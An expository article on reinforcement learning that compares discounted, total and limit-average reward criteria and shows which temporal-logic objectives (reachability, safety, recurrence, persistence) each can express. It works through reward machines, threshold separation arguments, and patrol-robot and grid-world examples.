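# Discounted, total and limit-average reward, and the temporal objectives each can express

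## Background: three ways to add up reward and four kinds of temporal objective

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numbers called rewards. Each time the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. This cycle repeats, often with no fixed end. The goal is to learn a way of acting that makes the rewards add up to as much as possible.

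The reward hypothesis is the much-quoted claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of reward, but it doesn't specify how to add the reward up. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists several readings in common use: a total over an episode that ends, an infinite sum with discounting, and an average. The total and the average rank behaviours the same way if every task lasts the same fixed number of steps, but all three readings can rank behaviours differently if the task never ends.

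It therefore matters which objectives each way of adding up reward can express. A designer may want a robot to reach one room, never enter another, keep returning to a charger, or settle somewhere for good. Each of these requirements applies to the robot's behaviour over unlimited time. To teach one of them by reward, the designer must find rewards whose sum, calculated in the chosen way, is largest only when the robot meets the requirement as reliably as the environment allows.

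### Environments, runs and policies

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state s₀, and a function P that gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ and so on. A policy maps the run so far to a probability for each action. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. These definitions follow *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), and much of the later work on this subject has adopted its vocabulary.

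A policy and an environment together determine the probability that a run begins with a given finite sequence of states and actions. This probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities along the sequence. A standard theorem extends these probabilities to sets of infinite runs, so "the probability that the robot visits the charger infinitely often" has an exact value, even though no one can observe an infinite run in full.

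In reinforcement learning the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities P. Alur and colleagues give it the states, the actions, the initial state s₀ and a simulator, which can be the real robot. One simulator function resets the system to s₀, and the other takes an action and returns a sampled next state. The person who writes the rewards usually has to choose them without knowing P either.

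A reward function assigns a number to each transition (a state, an action and the next state), regardless of what came before. We write rᵢ for the reward at step i. Because the environment is finite, there is a number M such that |rᵢ| ≤ M at every step.

### Discounted, total and limit-average reward

With E for the expected value over runs, the three criteria are:

- Discounted reward: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …], for a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1.
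- Total reward: E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …].
- Limit-average reward: the limit inferior, as t grows, of E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁)/t].

Discounted reward is always finite. The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ), so the whole expression lies between −M/(1−γ) and M/(1−γ).

Total reward is the simplest criterion to state, but also the one that fails most easily. If the agent earns 1 at every step, the total is infinite. If it earns +1 and −1 in turn, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles, so no total exists. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, avoid the second problem by allowing only nonnegative rewards under this criterion, which guarantees that the sum exists, though it may still be infinite. Two policies with infinite totals tie, however different they are. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward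 optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, treat an infinite total as no value, so it can't be compared with anything. In their account, the other two criteria were introduced in response to this problem. Ronald Howard turned to the average in 1960, and in 1962 David Blackwell took up discounting, which Richard Bellman had already studied.

Limit-average reward always lies between −M and M. Its definition uses the limit inferior because the running average may not converge. Suppose the rewards come in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, alternating between all ones and all zeros, starting with ones. The running average then keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3, and its limit inferior is 1/3. Some definitions use the limit superior instead, which here is 2/3. In a finite environment, the average converges under every memoryless policy, so the choice makes no difference for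 these policies.

Four reward streams are enough to show how far the criteria diverge.

| Reward stream | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Total | Limit-average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at step 0, then nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 at step 0, then nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing for 20 steps, then 1 at every step | about 1.22 | infinite | 1 |
| 1 at steps 0, 10, 20, … | about 1.54 | infinite | 0.1 |

Each column of the table ranks the rows differently. Under discounting, the single payment of 3 ranks highest. Under the long-run average, both single payments are worth zero. Total reward distinguishes the two single payments but not the two endless streams, even though one pays ten times as often as the other in the long run.

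Discounted reward gives most of its weight to early steps. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight. Limit-average reward depends only on long-run behaviour, so replacing the first million rewards with any others leaves its value unchanged.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Discounting is often a mathematical convenience, but Dewanto and Gallagher describe circumstances in which the factor γ is part of the environment. One is a real preference for early reward. For money, for example, (1−γ)/γ acts as an interest rate, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a little over 5 per cent per step.

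The other is random termination. Suppose that after every step the process stops with probability 1−γ, for example because someone switches the robot off or the engine fails. The process is then still going at step i with probability γⁱ, so the reward rᵢ adds γⁱrᵢ to the expected plain total. Summing over all i gives the discounted reward. The discounted sum over an endless run therefore equals the expected undiscounted sum over a run that ends at a random time, after 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

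This reading makes it easier to see what a discounting agent is preparing for. A requirement such as "keep coming back to the charger for ever" is hard to reconcile with a world that will probably end within ten steps. But as Dewanto and Gallagher point out, the chance of stopping, 1−γ, is the same in every state and after every action. The reading therefore misdescribes any process in which that chance depends on what the agent does, such as a robot breaking down more often on one route than on another.

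### Reaching, avoiding, returning, settling

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for statements about infinite sequences. It starts from basic propositions that are true or false at each step, such as b for "the robot is at the charger", and adds operators about time. The two used most here are F ("finally" or "eventually") and G ("globally" or "always"), which many papers write as ◇ and □. Four combinations of F and G have standard names.

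- Reachability, F b: b holds at some step.
- Safety, G b: b holds at every step.
- Recurrence, GF b: b holds infinitely often. Read from the outside in, the formula says that at every step there is still a b to come. Automata theorists call this a Büchi objective.
- Persistence, FG b: from some step on, b always holds. This is also called a co-Büchi objective.

*Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) illustrates the first three with a lift. The lift eventually visits the ground floor (reachability). The door at a floor is never open when the lift is elsewhere (safety). The lift keeps coming back to the ground floor (recurrence). An example of persistence is a heating system that fluctuates for a while and then holds the set temperature for good. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) equates persistence with what control engineers call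 stability, in which the system converges to a desired operating point and stays there.

Real specifications mix these objectives. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), an office robot must visit two offices infinitely often (two recurrence requirements), never enter the conference room while it is occupied (safety), and get to the break room at least once (reachability). LTL also has the operators "next" and "until" for finer statements about order, but every LTL formula is equivalent to some logical combination of recurrence and persistence formulas, so these two get most of the attention.

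The four objectives are ordered by strength. If b always holds on a run, then it holds from some point on; if it holds from some point on, then it holds infinitely often; and if it holds infinitely often, then it holds at least once. Negation pairs "always" with "eventually", and "from some point on" with "infinitely often". A run fails "eventually b" exactly when not-b always holds, and it fails "infinitely often b" exactly when not-b holds from some point on.

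Rewards are given step by step, and each can depend only on a finite beginning of a run, so the differences between objectives that matter most for reward concern what a finite beginning can prove or disprove. A single occurrence of b proves F b, but no finite beginning can disprove it. A single step without b disproves G b, but no finite beginning can prove it. GF b and FG b can be neither proved nor disproved this way, because b might still occur forever after or never again. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) defines the four kinds of objective using a test that each finite beginning passes or fails. A reachability formula requires at least one beginning to pass, a safety formula requires all of them to pass, a recurrence formula infinitely many, and a persistence formula all but finitely many.

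### How a temporal objective scores a policy

A run either satisfies a temporal objective or it doesn't. The score of a policy is the probability that a run under that policy satisfies the objective, and an optimal policy maximizes this probability. The maximum can be below 1, for example when the objective is to reach a target and every route there carries some risk of failure.

Two runs can satisfy the recurrence objective GF b equally well even if b holds far more often on one than on the other. Suppose b holds at steps 0, 10, 20, 30 and so on in the first run, but only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on in the second. Both runs satisfy GF b, yet the share of steps with b is one tenth on the first and shrinks to zero on the second. As Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) explain in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, average reward measures the rate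 at which reward accumulates, whereas recurrence measures the probability that the desired events keep happening forever. These are different kinds of quantity, but they are easy to confuse because both lie between 0 and 1 when each visit to b earns a reward of 1.

### Rewards with memory

An ordinary reward function cannot depend on the past, but some tasks require rewards that do. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office, and the environment's state records only where the robot is. The state when the robot arrives at the office is then the same with or without coffee, so an ordinary reward function must give the same reward in both cases.

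*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) solves this with a small finite automaton that runs alongside the environment. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for updating the internal state after each transition, and a separate reward function for each internal state. The coffee task takes two internal states. In the first, "no coffee yet", the reward is always 0, and the reward machine moves to the second state as soon as the robot reaches the coffee machine. In the second, "coffee in hand", the reward is 1 when the robot reaches the office. Reaching the office therefore gives a reward of 0 or 1 depending on whether the robot has already reached the coffee machine.

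A reward machine with a single internal state is an ordinary reward function. With more states, the rewards can depend on history, but only through the internal state, so an agent that sees both the environment's state and the machine's state faces an ordinary Markov decision process with ordinary rewards. Because its memory is finite, a reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count of, say, visits to a petrol station. Three internal states are enough to distinguish zero visits, one visit and more than one, which is how *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) handles a car that should refuel exactly once.

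Alur and colleagues use another two-state machine for reachability. It starts in a state "b not seen", where the reward is 0. On the first b it moves to "b seen", where it stays and gives a reward of 1 at every step. A run that reaches b, however late, has a limit-average reward of 1, and a run that never does has 0. A policy's expected limit-average reward is therefore exactly its probability of reaching b. Swapping the ones and zeros and replacing b with a forbidden event gives a machine for safety. Discounted reward doesn't match reachability in this way, because if the first b comes at step k, the machine gives a total of γᵏ/(1−γ), which shrinks as k grows, while the objective treats early and late visits alike.

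### The patrol robot

Returning to a charger is a common example of recurrence. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes a mobile robot that must recharge periodically among its other duties, and Wagner and colleagues mention an agent that must keep returning to a charging station. Our example is a patrol robot whose objective is GF b, where b means "the robot recharges at this step". At the start, the robot picks one of two routes.

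The risky route passes through a hazard on the first step. With probability 0.9 the robot gets through and recharges at that step and at every step after it. With probability 0.1 it breaks down at once, for good, and never recharges. Chance enters only on that first step. (If the robot ran a 10 per cent risk at every step, it would break down sooner or later with certainty, and the route would score 0.)

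The steady route is a ten-step loop with one charger, so the robot is certain to recharge at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on.

Under the recurrence objective, the steady route is better because it satisfies GF b with probability 1, while the risky route does so with probability 0.9. The risky robot recharges ten times as often when it survives, but that frequency does not affect the comparison. The example is adapted from *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), which compares certain success once every ten steps with a gamble that gives, with equal probability, success at every step or no success at all. The paper states that the frequency of reward does not matter.

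Reachability of the charger ranks the two routes in the same order as recurrence, with a score of 1 for the steady route and 0.9 for the risky one. The safety requirement "never break down" also ranks the steady route first. Persistence, which here would mean that from some point on the robot recharges at every step, reverses the order, with 0.9 for the risky route and 0 for the steady one. Preferring the risky route is therefore reasonable for a designer who wants persistence, but wrong for one who asked for recurrence.

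Suppose this designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each recharge and 0 otherwise. Under discounting with γ = 0.9, a robot that survives the risky route collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.0. The steady route is worth 1 + 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9²⁰ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 1.54.

| Route | Probability of GF b | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Limit-average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
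| Risky | 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 | infinite |
| Steady | 1 | about 1.54 | 0.1 | infinite |

An agent that maximises discounted or limit-average reward mistakenly takes the risky route. Total reward avoids this error only because it doesn't determine which route to take.

The stopping-time reading explains the figure of 1.54. With a 10 per cent chance of stopping after every step, the steady robot is sure of its recharge at step 0 but has only about a 35 per cent chance of reaching step 10. Raising γ lengthens the expected run, but with this reward it also increases the risky route's advantage, even though the steady route is the right choice. At γ = 0.99 the risky route is worth 90 and the steady route about 10.5, and as γ approaches 1 the ratio between them approaches nine to one, the same as in the long-run average. The two routes have equal value only when γ falls to about 0.1. At that point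 almost nothing counts except the first recharge, so the steady route catches up because its first recharge is certain, which has nothing to do with recurrence.

A natural repair is to subtract a penalty p for every step the robot spends broken down. The limit-average of the risky route becomes 0.9 − 0.1p, which is below the steady route's 0.1 when p exceeds 8. This threshold depends on the breakdown probability. If the hazard disables the robot one time in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 89, and the required penalty grows without bound as breakdown becomes rarer, while the steady route remains better under recurrence in all these cases. A designer who knew the probability could set p accordingly, but in reinforcement learning the designer usually doesn't know it, and no single penalty of this kind is large enough for every possible breakdown probability.

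## What it means for a reward to express an objective

Suppose the designer of the patrol robot sets a penalty of 9 for every step spent broken down. Under limit-average reward, this makes the agent take the steady route if the hazard disables the robot one time in ten, but not if it does so one time in a hundred. A designer with one robot in one measured building can say that this reward expresses recurrence, but a designer who has to fix the rewards before anyone has measured the hazard cannot. Much of the disagreement over what reward can express comes from people using "express" in different senses.

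### Four senses of "express"

The return of a single run is the discounted sum, the total or the long-run average of its rewards, depending on the criterion. A reward can express an objective in four senses.

- Separation: some threshold on the return splits the runs, with every satisfying run on the upper side and every violating run on the lower side.
- Exact value: for every policy, and for all transition probabilities, the expected return equals the probability of satisfying the objective.
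- Optimality in a known environment: in one particular environment, every policy that maximises expected return also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective.
- Optimality-preserving translation: the same holds for all transition probabilities, with a reward chosen before anyone knows them.

Automata theorists study separation under the name "cut-point languages". *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) defines the cut-point language of a scoring rule as the set of infinite sequences that score at least a given threshold. The paper borrows the idea from the theory of probabilistic automata, but its version compares single sequences and does not use probabilities.

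*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a sense of "express" close to optimality in a known environment. In its thought experiment, a designer looks for a reward function that gets a learner to carry out a chosen task in a given environment. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of finite stretches of behaviour. For a set of acceptable policies, the stricter of the paper's two definitions requires every policy in the set to be optimal and every other policy to be worse.

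A reward cannot always make every accepted policy optimal and every rejected policy suboptimal. In one example, there are two states with two actions each, which gives four deterministic memoryless policies, and Alice accepts all of them except the one that takes the second action in both states. If the three accepted policies are all optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the rejected policy is optimal too. The looser definition only requires every accepted policy to have a higher value than every rejected one, and Alice can achieve that by giving the second action a lower reward in each state.

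Temporal objectives don't need the strict version. A reward may favour some objective-optimal policies over others, as long as every reward-optimal policy is objective-optimal. Alur and colleagues build this condition into their definition of an optimality-preserving translation, a computable rule that takes the states, the actions, the initial state, the labels (which mark where each proposition holds) and the objective, and returns a reward. For every choice of transition probabilities, every policy that is optimal for that reward must also be optimal for the objective.

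### Which sense implies which

Exact value is the strictest of the four. If expected return and probability of satisfaction are equal for every policy, then maximising one maximises the other under all transition probabilities, so the reward is an optimality-preserving translation. Such a translation also guarantees optimality in each known environment.

Exact value also implies separation, at least for runs that are possible in a deterministic environment. A policy can follow any such run with certainty in that environment by playing its actions in order, so the expected return is the return of that run. This return must be 1 if the run satisfies the objective and 0 if it doesn't, so a threshold of 1/2 separates the two cases.

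The converses of these implications are false. Doubling all rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged but loses exact value, though this failure is trivial because halving the rewards restores it. The robot's penalty of 9 gives optimality when the breakdown probability is 0.1 but not when it is 0.01, so it isn't a translation.

Separation doesn't imply optimality either. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for its first recharge and nothing else, with γ = 0.9. Its return is positive exactly when it recharges at least once, so a threshold at zero separates the runs for reachability. Suppose also that it must choose between a charger it can try immediately, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stranded, and a reliable charger it reaches at step 10. The expected return is 0.9 for the first and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for the second, so the agent chooses the first even though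 the second guarantees a recharge. Separation is enough only if neither the environment nor the policy involves chance. In that case, an agent that maximises return picks a run that satisfies the objective whenever there is one.

It's less obvious that an optimality-preserving translation can exist without separation. Consider an environment with only two states, one where b holds and one where it doesn't, and a reward of 1 for each arrival in the b state. Under limit-average reward, every optimal policy is also optimal for "b infinitely often", whatever the transition probabilities:

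- If the agent can get back to b from the other state, the best average is positive. A policy that has some chance of abandoning b for good averages zero on those runs and can't do better than the best average on the rest, so it isn't reward-optimal.
- If the agent can't get back, recurrence requires staying in the b state for ever. If some action makes that certain, the best average is 1, and a policy reaches it only if b recurs with probability one. If no action does, every policy fails with certainty and they all tie.

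Yet a run that visits b only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies the objective with a long-run average of 0, the same as a run that never visits b. No threshold on this return therefore separates satisfying runs from violating ones. The translation is still valid because its guarantee covers only reward-optimal policies, and the policy that produces this run is not optimal.

Separation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good behaviour once chance is involved. It is still worth checking, because a criterion that fails at separation can't achieve exact value, and because it isolates the effect of combining rewards from the effect of probabilities.

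### What a threshold on the return can separate

| Return | Eventually b | Always b | b infinitely often | From some point on, always b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted | yes | yes | no | no |
| Total | yes | yes | yes, if the threshold is infinite | yes, if the threshold is infinite |
| Limit-average, finite reward machine | yes | yes | no | no |

The failures in the discounted and limit-average rows have different causes, although the rows look the same. Limit-average reward fails only because its memory is finite, whereas discounted reward fails however much memory it has.

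### Discounted return is continuous

Take two runs that agree on their first n transitions. A reward machine reads the same things on both and pays the same first n rewards. After that, the rewards at each step can differ by at most D, the gap between the highest and the lowest possible reward. The two returns therefore differ by at most

γⁿD + γⁿ⁺¹D + γⁿ⁺²D + … = γⁿD/(1−γ),

which shrinks to zero as n grows. The argument nowhere uses the size of the machine, so it also covers rewards that depend on the entire past, provided they stay within fixed bounds.

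A long enough beginning of a run determines its return to any desired accuracy, a property mathematicians call continuity. In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) call a scoring rule "discounting" if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the values still possible in every run lie within that tolerance of each other. This definition doesn't require powers of γ, so the limits that follow apply to every scoring rule that satisfies it.

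If a run's return exceeds a threshold v by some margin, the first n steps guarantee this once γⁿD/(1−γ) is smaller than that margin. Likewise, if the return is below v, finitely many steps are enough to guarantee it. Chatterjee et al. use this bound in *Quantitative Languages* to show that whenever one of two automata with discounted scores gives an infinite sequence a strictly higher score than the other, some finite prefix of the sequence proves it.

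Comparing the discounted return with a threshold can express reachability and safety. For "eventually b", a reward of 1 at every b makes the return more than 0 exactly when b occurs. For "always b", a reward of -1 at every step without b makes the return at least 0 exactly when b never fails. Reachability therefore uses a strict threshold and safety a non-strict one. Chatterjee and colleagues define the inequality as always "at least". Under that definition, a discounted return could not express reachability at all, because the returns of runs with b first at step n get arbitrarily close to the return of the run with no b as n grows.

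### Why no discounted threshold captures recurrence

Suppose that some discounted reward, with any memory whatever, separates the runs with infinitely many b's from the rest. There are two cases.

If the threshold is strict, a run satisfies recurrence exactly when its return exceeds v. The run in which b always holds satisfies recurrence, so its return exceeds v by some margin. A run in which b holds until step n and never again violates recurrence, so its return is at most v. But the two runs agree for n steps, and for large n their returns differ by less than the margin, which is a contradiction.

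If the threshold is non-strict, a run satisfies recurrence exactly when its return is at least v. The run in which b never holds violates recurrence, so its return is below v by some margin. The run in which b holds at every step after step n satisfies recurrence, so its return is at least v. For large n, the two returns again differ by less than this margin, so both statements cannot be true.

Suppose the reward is 1 for each b and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. A run with b at each of the first 100 steps and never afterwards has a return of about 9.9997 out of 10, although it violates recurrence. A run that satisfies recurrence but has its first b at step 100 has a return of at most about 0.0003. Other rewards change these numbers, but none can separate the runs that satisfy recurrence from those that violate it. Scoring satisfying runs low instead of high doesn't help either, because changing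 the sign of every reward would make them score high again, and no reward can separate the runs that way.

A threshold cannot capture persistence of b either. A run violates persistence exactly when not-b holds infinitely often, so if a threshold captured persistence, the runs on its other side would be the runs where not-b recurs. The argument that no threshold captures recurrence of b rules this out, since it applies equally to not-b.

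These classes of objective have names in topology. A set of runs is open if every run in it has a finite beginning that guarantees membership, as with reachability. It is closed if every run outside it has a finite beginning that rules membership out, as with safety. When the return is continuous, "return more than v" is open and "return at least v" is closed. Recurrence, which is neither open nor closed, is a countable intersection of open sets: b occurs after step 1, and after step 2, and so on for every step. Persistence is a countable union of closed sets: b always holds from step 1, or from step 2, and so on. Boker and colleagues place reachability and safety on the first level of a hierarchy of difficulty, and recurrence (which they call "response") and persistence on the second.

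### The missing gap

Continuity also shows that discounting can't give exact value, even for reachability. Exact value would require a return of 1 on every satisfying run and 0 on every violating run. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, two runs that agree for 22 steps have returns less than 1 apart, so they would have to have the same return. The first 22 steps would therefore determine whether a run satisfies the objective. This is possible for "recharge within the first 20 steps", but not for "recharge eventually" if the robot can delay recharging for arbitrarily long.

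Chatterjee and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every sequence's discounted score is at least some fixed distance from the threshold, a fixed number of steps determines whether the score is above it, so a finite automaton can recognise the sequences above the threshold by remembering that many steps. Reachability has no such fixed distance under discounting, because the return of a run that reaches b at step k approaches the return of a run that never does as k grows. Alur and colleagues show that late arrival also prevents discounted reward from expressing reachability under the weaker requirement that the translation preserve optimality.

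Without a gap, thresholds can also produce objectives that are not omega-regular. Chatterjee and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each letter a in a sequence of a's and b's, with a rational discount factor above 1/2, and take the set of sequences with a return of at least 1. For some sequence, no finite prefix settles whether the return will reach 1, because continuing with only a's would bring it to at least 1 and continuing with only b's would leave it below 1. An automaton that recognised this set would need an unlimited number of states to track how much return is still missing. So the objectives that discounted thresholds can express overlap with the omega-regular objectives, but neither class contains the other.

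### Total reward puts the threshold at infinity

Continuity depends on later rewards counting for less and less. Under total reward they count in full, which makes separation easy. For example, a memoryless reward of 1 at each step where b holds has an infinite total exactly when b holds infinitely often. A memoryless reward of -1 at each step where b fails has a finite total exactly when b holds from some point on.

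Unlike discounted rewards, the total rewards of two runs can be infinitely far apart even if the runs agree for their first n steps, however large n is. In the pair of runs that ruled out a non-strict discounted threshold, the run with no b has a total of 0, and the run with b at every step after step n has an infinite total.

The infinite threshold is essential here. When rewards are nonnegative and their total exceeds a finite number, the running total exceeds that number after finitely many steps, so "total more than 5" is an open set, like reachability. An infinite total means that the running total eventually exceeds every positive integer. This is a countable intersection of open sets, the same form as recurrence.

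Reachability and safety need only finite totals. For reachability, a machine can give a reward of 1 at the first b and 0 at every other step, so the total is 1 if b occurs and 0 otherwise. For safety, it can give −1 at the first failure instead, so the total is −1 if a failure occurs and 0 otherwise. Total reward can also express recurrence on single runs, but this doesn't carry over to expected values, because any chance of recharging infinitely often makes the expected total infinite.

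### Limit-average reward and ever rarer events

The two-state reward machine for reachability gives an average of 1 to runs that reach the target and 0 to those that don't, which is the widest possible gap. The obvious reward for recurrence, 1 per b, works for runs that consist of a finite start followed by one cycle repeated forever. The average of such a run is positive exactly when the cycle contains a b, which is exactly when b recurs.

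Sequences that end in a repeating cycle are a poor test, though, because one automaton can score at least as high as another on all of them and still score lower on other sequences. *Quantitative Languages* describes two such automata with limit-average scores. The first gives every sequence of a's and b's a score of 1. The second chooses once, at some point in the sequence, whether to collect 2 for each a or 2 for each b from then on. If the sequence ends in a repeating cycle, the second can always score at least 1 by choosing a letter that makes up at least half of the cycle. But if the sequence has blocks of a's and b's that grow fast enough, the running share of each letter repeatedly falls below one third, and the second automaton scores at most 2/3.

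If b occurs infinitely often but with vanishing frequency, a reward of 1 per b averages 0, just as it does when b occurs only finitely often. A machine might also reward the steps between the b's, but no finite machine that reads only whether b holds can use average reward to distinguish infinitely many b's from finitely many. The proof adapts a construction by Alur and colleagues.

1. Let the machine read labels until it enters a group of internal states that it can never leave and in which every state can reach every other. Every finite machine has such a group within reach of its starting state.
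2. From there, let it read "no b" until an internal state repeats. Call this state u. The labels read between the two visits to u form a quiet loop, which contains no b.
3. From u, let the machine read one b, and then whatever labels bring it back to u. Call this loop the detour.
4. Build one run that goes to u and then follows the quiet loop for ever. It contains only finitely many b's.
5. Build another that goes to u and then follows the quiet loop once, the detour, the quiet loop twice, the detour, the quiet loop three times, and so on. It contains infinitely many b's.

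If the quiet loop takes k steps and the detour d steps, then after n rounds the second run has spent nd steps on detours and kn(n+1)/2 steps on quiet loops, so the share of time spent on detours tends to zero. Since the machine always returns to the same internal state u, each quiet loop gives the same rewards as in the first run. Both runs therefore have the same limit-average return, the average over one quiet loop, although only the second satisfies recurrence. Swapping b and not-b gives the same result for persistence, since a run on which b fails infinitely often but ever more rarely has the same return as a run on which b eventually stops failing.

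Separation can still fail when the machine also reads the environment's state, because in the two-state environment the state shows only whether b holds. That environment does have an optimality-preserving translation, so the impossibility proof for single runs doesn't settle whether a machine with access to the state can preserve optimality in larger environments.

An unlimited counter would remove the obstacle. Suppose the reward at every step is 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of b's so far. If b occurs infinitely often, N grows without bound and the average reward tends to 1. If b stops after N occurrences, the average tends to 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, which is below 1. The limit average is therefore at least 1 exactly when b occurs infinitely often, but no reward machine can keep an unlimited count.

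Topology is therefore not the obstacle for limit-average reward. The average is at least 1 when, for every tolerance, there is a step after which the running average never falls more than that tolerance below 1. This condition has one more alternation between "for every" and "there is" than recurrence or persistence. Chatterjee and colleagues note that such sets can reach the third level of the hierarchy, which is higher than any omega-regular objective.

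A finite-memory agent and a finite environment together form a finite Markov chain, so with probability one, anything that recurs does so with a positive long-run frequency. But that frequency can be arbitrarily small, so the return of a run with very rare b's can be arbitrarily close to the return of a run with none. Alur and colleagues use this to show that no single label-reading machine works for recurrence in every environment, by weighing a small risk of failure against a very low frequency of b's.

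## Turning persistence into recurrence: which automata a reward can follow

A finite automaton can recognise any omega-regular objective. Its acceptance condition lists the transitions that must keep recurring and, in some types of automaton, those that must eventually stop. In 2014, researchers tried taking rewards directly from this condition, with positive reward for the first group and negative reward for the second. This failed for two separate reasons, one of which led to a different type of automaton.

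### The product environment

A Büchi automaton accepts a run if the run takes transitions from a designated accepting set infinitely often. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next label fix the next state, so each run of the environment produces exactly one run of the automaton.

The product environment runs the two side by side, as with a reward machine. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state, and each step works as follows:

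1. The agent sees (s, q) and takes an action a.
2. The environment moves to s′ with its usual probability.
3. The automaton reads the label of this step and moves from q to q′.
4. The new product state is (s′, q′).

The automaton does not affect the environment, so the transition probabilities stay the same. A memoryless policy in the product can act differently in the same environment state, depending on the automaton state q. In the original environment, it is therefore a finite-memory policy, with q as its memory.

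### Accepting end components

An end component is a set of states, each with a set of permitted actions, that meets two conditions. No permitted action can lead out of the set, and the agent can get from any state in it to any other by permitted actions. Luca de Alfaro's 1998 thesis proved the two facts about end components on which Hahn and colleagues rely:

- Once inside an end component, the agent can stay for ever and take every permitted action in every state infinitely often, with probability one. Choosing among the permitted actions at random is enough.
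- Under any policy, the states and actions that recur for ever form an end component, with probability one. If an action that recurs has some chance of leading to a state, then that state recurs too.

For a Büchi automaton, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. An agent that reaches such a component can then satisfy the objective with probability 1. Conversely, almost every run that satisfies the objective ends up in an accepting end component, because the transitions it keeps taking form an end component and include an accepting one. The highest probability of satisfying the objective is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component and staying there.

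When the patrol robot's objective is "recharge infinitely often", the ten-step loop and the state the robot is in after surviving the hazard are both accepting end components. The broken-down state is also an end component, but it contains no recharge, so it is not accepting. The steady route reaches an accepting end component with probability 1 and the risky route with probability 0.9, the same scores as before.

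This reduces any question about infinite behaviour to a question about reaching a set of states. Someone who knows the environment can find the components by searching its graph, but a learner doesn't know which transitions are possible, so the reward has to come from the automaton alone.

### Why persistence is harder

No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises persistence, FG b. Suppose one did, and let it read b at every step. This sequence satisfies FG b, so the automaton eventually takes an accepting transition. After that transition, insert one step without b, then continue with b at every step. The new sequence still satisfies FG b, so the automaton must later take another accepting transition. Because the automaton is deterministic, changing the continuation never undoes the accepting transitions it has already taken. Repeating the insertion forever therefore produces a sequence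 with infinitely many accepting transitions, which the automaton accepts although b fails infinitely often.

Rabin automata avoid this by also specifying which transitions must eventually stop. A Rabin condition consists of pairs, each with a good set and a bad set of transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes good transitions infinitely often and bad transitions only finitely often. One state and one pair are enough for FG b if steps with b are good and steps without b are bad. Every omega-regular objective has a deterministic Rabin automaton, though some need many pairs.

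### Paying for good transitions and charging for bad ones

In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Sadigh, Kim and colleagues turned each Rabin pair into a reward function on the product. The agent gets a positive reward R₊ in the pair's good set, a penalty R₋ in its bad set and nothing elsewhere, and future rewards are discounted. The designer runs the learner once for each pair, then checks whether any resulting policy satisfies the objective with probability one.

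The paper claimed that if some policy satisfies the objective with probability one, then for some pair, a discount factor γ close enough to 1 and a large enough R₋ make every reward-optimal policy satisfy it too. With γ close to 1, good transitions that recur forever outweigh any penalties on the way to them, and with a large R₋, a policy that keeps taking bad transitions loses more reward than it gains.

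The experiments were consistent with this, but they did not test the choice between Rabin pairs because both objectives had only one. In the first, an agent in a 5 × 5 grid had to visit two regions infinitely often and avoid a third. In the second, a controller for two traffic signals had to keep two queues at 30 vehicles or fewer from some point on, clear two others repeatedly and respect a minimum signal time. Combining 320 traffic states with a 37-state automaton gave a product of 11,840 states, and the learned controller often met the specification in simulation.

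### The grid world with two pairs

The 2018 counterexample by Hahn and colleagues has four cells, arranged in a square. The agent starts in one corner. The other cell in its row is labeled g₀, the other cell in its column is labeled g₁, and the diagonally opposite cell is forbidden. In every cell the agent can either rest, staying where it is, or go, moving to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The objective is to settle in g₀ or settle in g₁, without ever entering the forbidden cell.

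The solution is to go once and then rest. This succeeds with probability 1 because the agent lands in g₀ or g₁, and either is acceptable.

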